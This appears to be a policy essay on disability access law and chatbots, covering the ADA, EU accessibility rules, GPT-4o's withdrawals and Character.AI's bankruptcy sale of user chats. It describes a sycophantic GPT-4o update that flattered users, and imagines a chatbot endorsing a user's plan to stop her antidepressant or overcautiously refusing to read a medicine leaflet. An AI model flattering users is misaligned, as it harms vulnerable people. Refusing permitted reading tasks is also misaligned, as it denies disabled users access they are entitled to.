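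In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 21% of blind and low-vision users of AI image descriptions said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026, *Innovation for Access*). One respondent asked for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Blind users can't check a description by looking, but they also use these tools far more often (51% daily, compared with 9% of sighted users), so greater exposure may explain part of the difference.

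Be My Eyes tells users not to rely on Be My AI for medicines, doses or other safety matters, and lets them call a volunteer from within the chat. The volunteer is a much better safeguard than the warning, because blind people need to read their medicine labels. Participants in the diary study used the study's app to do this, even though the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on it.

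Users also have little control over how Be My AI answers. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 418 interactions between 11 blind people and the app, first in a laboratory and then over ten days of ordinary life. In daily use, a typical interaction contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. Users could not ask a question with their first photo, so someone looking for her keys had to listen to a general description of the room first. The app also did not save users' preferences. Participants judged most interactions successful, though a few accepted wrong answers that they could not easily verify, about things like microwave controls.

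Some of this is improving. In *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, Keverenge (2026) reports that Google's general-purpose chatbot now has a mode for blind users that tells them how to move the camera.

### The Americans with Disabilities Act

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people. Title III applies a similar ban to businesses that serve the public.

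Only Title II has a detailed rule for websites and apps. It requires them to meet level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.1, a technical standard covering matters such as colour contrast and use without a mouse. In April 2026 the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* delayed the rule by a year. Governments serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028, according to CTAS's *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*. The requirements have not changed, but Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* notes that the department plans to review them further.

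The rule also covers services that a public body offers through another company, according to Jackson Lewis' *DOJ Extends Public Entities' Compliance Deadline for ADA-Related Website Accessibility*. A city that licenses a chatbot for its website must therefore make sure blind residents can use it.

Public bodies must also communicate with disabled people as effectively as with everyone else. If a city relied on AI to describe its maps and the descriptions were often wrong, this older duty could make their accuracy a legal matter. The duty would not help a blind resident whose own app misread a letter from the city.

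Title III has no equivalent web standard, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) describes one only as a future possibility. Courts disagree about whether Title III covers a business that exists only online. In 2012, a federal court in Massachusetts let deaf customers sue Netflix over missing captions. In 2015, a federal appeals court in California rejected a similar claim because Netflix's service was not connected to any physical place. A chatbot provider could argue that its service also lacks such a connection.

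Where Title III does apply, a business must make reasonable changes to its policies for disabled customers unless the changes would fundamentally alter its service. A blind user could argue that a provider must therefore change a rule against describing faces. The provider could defend the rule on safety grounds, but it would have to point to real risks rather than speculation. That seems a sensible test for a refusal, though no court appears to have applied it to a language model. A successful private plaintiff would get a court order and legal fees, but no damages.

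### The European Accessibility Act and the AI Act

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. e-include's *The European Accessibility Act* explains that the Act covers only the products and services on its two lists. According to Freshfields' *Inclusivity by design*, these include computers, smartphones, e-readers, consumer banking, e-books, electronic communications and e-commerce. Chatbots are not listed, so the Act covers a chatbot only as part of a listed product or service.

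A general-purpose chatbot is most likely to fall under the Act as an e-commerce service. The Act defines e-commerce as services provided online at a consumer's request "with a view to concluding a consumer contract". This plainly covers the page where a customer buys a subscription, but it is less clear whether it covers her later conversations with the chatbot.

| Chatbot | ADA | European Accessibility Act |
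|---|---|---|
| A city's chatbot for parking permits | Title II, with the web standard from 2027 or 2028 | Usually outside, but a separate EU directive covers public bodies' websites |
| A bank's helpdesk chatbot | Title III, with no specific web standard | Covered as part of consumer banking |
| A general-purpose chatbot | Title III, but only in some courts | The purchase is covered, the conversation possibly not |
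| Be My AI | Title III, but only in some courts | Doubtful, because it is free to users |

Covered services must present information in ways people can perceive and understand, be operable, and work with assistive technology. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover are exempt, and larger ones can argue that a requirement would impose a disproportionate burden.

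The EU's AI Act adds two accessibility duties. Article 16 will require providers of high-risk systems to meet EU accessibility requirements, once the high-risk duties apply. Article 50 already requires that the notice telling users they are talking to an AI meet the applicable accessibility requirements. If a chatbot is outside the high-risk class, the notice is therefore the only part of the conversation that the AI Act requires to be accessible to a blind user.

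The Act may also discourage useful descriptions. Some people in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey used AI to learn the mood of people in photos. Under the Act, reporting that a friend is smiling is not emotion recognition, but inferring from her face that she is happy may be. A system intended to make such inferences is high-risk, so a cautious provider might have its model describe only the smile. That would probably be an acceptable loss, since the user can infer the friend's mood from the description.

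### Assistive technology depends on use

The US Assistive Technology Act defines an assistive technology device as any item or product system "used to increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities" of disabled people. The item can be an ordinary commercial product, whatever its maker's purpose. A general-purpose chatbot therefore becomes assistive technology when a blind person uses it to read her mail.

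A chatbot can easily qualify as assistive technology because the category places no duties on its provider. The Act funds state programmes that demonstrate, lend and reuse devices and help people pay for them. It does not require providers to test their products or meet a minimum standard of accuracy.

EU device law, by contrast, defines medical devices to include products that their makers intend as "compensation for" a disability, which is why spectacles and hearing aids are devices. AccessibleEU's *Be My AI* lists the app among assistive products, but that label has no legal effect. Be My Eyes offers the app specifically to blind people, so a regulator could argue that it is also a medical device, perhaps in Class I. The same argument could apply to Google's new mode for blind users in Gemini. A chatbot would not be a medical device merely because a disabled person finds it useful.

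Accessibility law can give disabled users access to a chatbot and some control over its form, such as larger text or compatibility with their own screen reader. It does not give them control over how long the answers are or what the model refuses to describe. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that providers not censor descriptions without the user's consent, but neither kind of law requires this.

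Truthfulness gets even less protection, apart from the duty of effective communication, and crisis response gets none. Yet disabled people use AI for more than reading labels. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the foundation's full survey of 1,735 adults, 1,070 of them disabled, about 8% had used AI for psychotherapy or mental health support. A chatbot could meet every accessibility standard and still answer a suicidal user badly.

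### Dana's letters and her medicine leaflet

Dana's chatbot is assistive technology under the American definition because she uses it to help with letters that her dyslexia makes hard to read. A state programme might help her try it alongside dedicated reading software, and a college or employer might have to let her use it, but the chatbot's provider gains no new duty towards her.

Dyslexia usually counts as a disability under the ADA, which lists reading among the major activities it protects. Olivier's *Digital accessibility* notes that European accessibility rules also extend beyond blindness to mental and intellectual impairments. But technical standards serve Dana less well than they serve a blind user. The web guidelines' reading-level criterion belongs to the stricter level AAA, which the Title II rule does not require, so a city's chatbot could comply and still answer her in dense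 official prose. Research also offers little guidance, since only 58 people in the foundation's survey had a learning disability.

Suppose Dana photographs the leaflet from the packet on the night she asks about her antidepressant. The chatbot might refuse to read it because it concerns medication, or might misread a dose. Unlike a blind user, she could check the dose on the leaflet herself, though she may not think to. Accessibility law might ensure that she can have the answer read aloud, but not that the answer is correct or that the chatbot asks whether she is in danger.

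If the provider had the model refuse all requests involving medicines, Dana would lose access to a leaflet that other people can read. The provider could instead have the model read the leaflet word for word, tell her when the photo is unclear, and refer her to a pharmacist for the decision about stopping the medicine.

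## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the sale of Character.AI: the chatbot as essential service

A disabled person who uses a chatbot to read her post may depend on it as heavily as on her electricity supply, yet accessibility law does not oblige the provider to keep it running. An electricity company usually cannot cut off a paying customer at will or stop serving a town without permission, but chatbot providers mostly can withdraw their services freely. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that some of its customers loved, and the company behind Character.AI went bankrupt and put its users' conversations up for sale.

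### The three withdrawals of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, more flattering. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The company explained that it had started using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of customers looked good. Users lost little from the withdrawal because they got the previous version back.

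When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. So many paying customers protested that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) observes that some users had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing manner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

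On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. The reasons it gave were that newer models now let customers adjust qualities such as warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could select it, because free users could not. It probably still represents several hundred thousand people. Not all of them were attached to the model, since some of those who had asked for its return wanted it for creative work.

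The announcement did not mention safety, although much of the litigation against OpenAI concerns conversations with GPT-4o. The company also kept selling the model through its API, which lets developers build their own products on it. OpenAI had named GPT-5.1 as one of the replacements shaped by GPT-4o's admirers. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, also from OpenAI, says that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than six weeks after the announcement.

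Organisations get more help with such changes than individuals. OpenAI gives business and education customers temporary access to some older models while they adapt their work (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Individuals who have come to rely on a model's manner have no equivalent option, perhaps because they have less bargaining power than a company with thousands of accounts.

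### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits, and dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company described itself to the bankruptcy court as an "entertainment platform", much as it had in *Garcia*. Its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), warned that the company would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Until then, subscriptions would continue, and users could export their data or delete their accounts.

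Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale needed to protect users' conversations, many of which concerned mental health and relationships. They also feared that a buyer could lift the company's voluntary restrictions on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states set nine conditions for a buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract that the company filed in November.

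US bankruptcy law provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman when a sale of personal data would break the seller's privacy policy. The states and the Justice Department's bankruptcy official asked for one. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), Character Technologies replied that its policy already allowed the transfer, and the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

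The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company one day old. It offered $10 million under terms that put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The judge let the bid open the auction only if Character Technologies revealed the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

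By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each conversation is linked to a profile, an internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data. The states quoted the company's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

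Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI promises that users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption", and that no under-18 accounts or data will pass to the buyer. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for certain assets, including a licence to some of the technology. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

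Excluding minors is a real gain for the states, although the accounts sold may still include that of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. For adults, the announcement includes the buyer's commitment to high privacy standards but mentions no limit on resale. Adults also have conflicting interests in the sale. A character without its record of past conversations is hardly the same character, so a user who wants to keep it needs the buyer to have her chats, while a user who left years ago gains nothing from the transfer. The court could satisfy both by letting the buyer open a user's old chats only after she logs in and agrees.

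### The Moxie robot

An earlier shutdown affected children. The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a robot about a foot tall with the voice of an eight-year-old boy, to help children practise social skills such as taking turns. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it had run out of money, and parents posted videos of their children sobbing and pleading for their friend.

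Embodied released software called OpenMoxie so that owners could run the robot themselves. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) criticise the release as late, poorly supported and too technical for most families. They showed 72 American adults a four-minute compilation of the videos and asked whether such a service should have to continue after its company closes. Opinion split almost evenly. Supporters suggested basic functions that work offline, better funding or a government guarantee, while opponents cited business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. The sample is small, but the level of opposition is striking because the participants had just watched children cry.

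### What utilities owe their customers

Essential-service law covers businesses such as electricity, water and telephone companies. Legislators usually justify it by arguing that people can hardly live without the service and cannot easily switch providers, because one company owns the local wires or pipes. The duties vary by country and industry, but six are common.

| Duty | What it means for a utility | What ChatGPT and Character.AI users had |
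|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Connect anyone in the area who pays and meets reasonable conditions | The provider could close an account under its terms of use |
| Non-discrimination | Give similar customers the same terms | General civil rights and disability law only |
| Fair prices | Charge prices that a regulator approves or caps | The provider set its own prices |
| Notice before disconnection | Warn the customer in writing, often with extra protection for people who are seriously ill | No notice for GPT-4o in August 2025, fifteen days in 2026 |
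| Approval before closure | Get a regulator's permission, as US telephone companies must before they stop serving a community | No permission needed; a court reviewed Character.AI's sale because the company was bankrupt |
| Resilience | Maintain backup equipment and plans to restore supply | Largely the provider's choice |

No legislature appears to have applied these duties as a set to chatbots, and American regulators could not easily do so on their own. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission could not regulate internet access as a common carrier service, the category that covers traditional telephone calls. A chatbot resembles telephone service even less than internet access does, so Congress or a state would probably have to write a new law.

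### The nearest European rules

EU consumer law comes closest to regulating the removal of a model. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers digital services that people pay for with money and, in most cases, with personal data, so it can apply to free accounts. Article 19 lets a provider change an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it working properly if four conditions are met:

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
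- the change costs the consumer nothing extra;
- the provider explains the change clearly;
- if the change would harm her use of the service more than slightly, the provider tells her reasonably far in advance and lets her end the contract free of charge within 30 days.

She has no right to cancel under this article if the provider lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and it still works properly. That exception gives providers a reason to keep an old model available for a time. But a right to cancel does not bring GPT-4o back for someone who misses it. It is also unclear whether a colder manner counts as harm to her use, because the directive's test for harm is objective. A court might find that a model that writes better and makes fewer mistakes is an improvement, however much she preferred the old one.

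ChatGPT is now subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU law that regulates online intermediaries. The European Commission has designated it a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users there.

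OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which under the Act include serious harm to people's mental well-being, every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Independent auditors will check its compliance, and approved researchers may get access to data. These duties could catch a sycophantic update, but they do not oblige OpenAI to keep a model available. The designation also rests on ChatGPT's search function, so it is uncertain how far the duties apply to a conversation in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

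The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, classes larger companies in listed sectors such as energy, health and drinking water as "essential" or "important" entities. They must have backups and recovery plans, and must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. NIS2 does not list chatbots, but it does list search engines and cloud computing services, so OpenAI may be covered for part of its business. The directive would then help users during an attack or an outage. It would not have affected OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o, because a planned retirement is not an incident.

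The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that controls access to "essential private services" and public benefits, for example by scoring loan applicants, setting health insurance prices or deciding who qualifies for a benefit. A chatbot does not count as high-risk just because its users would struggle without it.

### When users want to keep a harmful model

A duty to get approval before closing a service would have been dangerous in April 2025, when OpenAI needed to withdraw the flattering update at once. Every week of hearings would have exposed millions of people to a model that encouraged their anger and doubts. The customers who object most to a withdrawal may also be those the model has harmed most, since its sycophancy is part of why they became attached to it. In August, OpenAI quickly restored a model with known faults because customers missed it, a mild case of what Knox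 and colleagues call the "empathic shutdown problem". A right to continuity would let such customers oppose a withdrawal through the law as well as through commercial pressure.

Utilities have a workable answer to the same problem. A gas company may shut off a leaking pipe immediately, without asking the regulator, but it cannot use the leak as an excuse to stop serving the street. A chatbot provider could likewise withdraw a dangerous version at once and restore the last safe one, as OpenAI did in April. If it planned to retire a version, it would have to give notice and help users move. Makers of AI medical devices also need notice when another company changes the model their devices run on.

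The rule would need to stop providers from calling every retirement a safety measure. A regulator could require providers to publish the test results that justified an emergency withdrawal, and check those results afterwards. GPT-4o's final retirement would probably have failed that check, because OpenAI cited low use and better replacements and went on supplying the model to developers. It would have counted as an ordinary retirement, which requires a notice period, and the fifteen days OpenAI gave looks short for people who had used the model daily for over a year.

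A longer notice period also has drawbacks. If a model fosters dependence, three more months with it may deepen users' attachment. Old models also take up computing power that could serve far more people. The provider of a companion chatbot might do better to announce the end date early, reduce the model's emotional intensity in the meantime and suggest other sources of support. Nobody appears to have tested whether a gradual ending hurts users less than a sudden one.

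### Serving people who may be dangerous

A strict duty to serve could force a provider to keep an account open for someone planning an attack. Florida's lawsuit blames OpenAI partly for shootings by people who had consulted ChatGPT, so under such a duty the company might be sued whether it served a customer or refused him.

Utility law already lets a company disconnect customers who do not pay, tamper with the meter or endanger the network. A telephone company generally has no right to cut off customers for what they say, because the line only carries their words. If they are plotting a crime, that is a matter for the police. A chatbot provider has a much stronger claim to refuse service, because the chatbot composes its own words and might supply part of the plan.

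A provider can refuse a dangerous request without cutting off the user, and still answer the next one about a tax form. Suspending an account is harsher, so it calls for better evidence, a stated reason and an appeal to a person. Threat-detection software will flag some innocent people who rely on the chatbot for reading or work. Suspended users could perhaps keep a basic mode that only reads documents aloud, though even that would need limits for someone trying to understand bomb-making instructions.

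Users who talk about suicide need the opposite kind of protection. A provider that fears a lawsuit might close their accounts, leaving them alone in a crisis. Many American states make electricity companies postpone disconnection when a doctor certifies that someone in the home is seriously ill. A similar rule could stop a chatbot provider from closing an account because the user is in crisis until it had put the user in touch with a person who could help. The rule would still have to let the provider end a conversation that was making the user worse.

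### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

K. Sabeel Rahman, a law professor, argued in *The New Utilities* (2018) that public utility law should extend to private companies that control infrastructure others depend on, including internet platforms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, applies that legal tradition to AI. They point out that few companies compete in chips, cloud computing and the largest models. Their remedies include separating those businesses from ones that compete with their customers, requiring them to treat customers equally, and building a public alternative.

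These proposals mainly address market power. Equal treatment would help a small company whose companion app runs on a rival's model, because the rival could not cut the company off to favour its own app. The app's users would benefit indirectly. The proposals would help users less if a provider retired a model for everyone on the same day, because that treats all customers alike.

The most common objection is that chatbots are not a natural monopoly. A street usually has only one set of water pipes, but a dissatisfied ChatGPT user can open Claude or Gemini in a minute. This largely defeats the case for price control, which might also protect the biggest companies by burdening their smaller competitors. The objection is weaker against the case for continuity of service, because a user can take her letters to another chatbot but can't easily take the months of shared history or the manner she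 valued. EU data protection law gives her a right to take personal data elsewhere, though Yang and colleagues consider the technical means underdeveloped.

In the United States, free speech is another obstacle to requiring providers to keep a model's personality the same, because that requirement, unlike a notice period, would govern what the model says.

A duty to serve also does not fund a company that has run out of money. When an energy supplier fails in Great Britain, the regulator, Ofgem, moves its customers to another supplier without interrupting their power. This works because electricity is the same whoever sells it. Character.AI's bankruptcy had a roughly similar result, since the buyer at auction plans to continue the service. But the process exists to repay creditors, and the platform would have closed if nobody had bid enough.

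Full utility regulation therefore looks like a poor fit for most chatbots, at least while customers can choose among several good ones. A narrower law on how services are shut down or sold would address what happened to users of GPT-4o, Character.AI and Moxie. It could require providers to give a minimum period of notice, let users export their data in a format another service can read, get users' consent before giving old conversations to a buyer, and, for products sold as companions, set aside money to run the service for a few months if the company fails. The reserve requirement would be hardest on small companies, which are also the most likely to fail.

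### Dana after the notice

Suppose Dana's provider tells her that it will retire her model in fifteen days. The new model will probably read her letters at least as well, but her evenings may feel different, and she might reasonably mourn the old model's manner. If she lived in the EU and the change harmed her use enough, she could cancel within 30 days, but she would then lose both the chatbot's company and its help with her letters.

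The replacement might still be better for her on the night she asks about her antidepressant. A model that had spent months agreeing with her could be more likely to approve of her decision to stop taking it than a less sycophantic one. In that case, a right to keep the old model would have protected the relationship but left her with a worse answer.

She would gain more from rules on suspension. If the provider's software flagged her for mentioning depression and missed medication, a utility-style rule could require the provider to give her a reason, have a person review the case and help her reach someone before closing her account. If the provider went bankrupt, a consent rule would let her decide whether a buyer could read what she had said about her illness.

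Water companies must meet purity standards as well as keep the taps running. The equivalent standard for Dana would limit how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. The proposals to treat AI as a utility focus on access and market power, so even a provider that met all six duties in the table could consistently give her the wrong answer.
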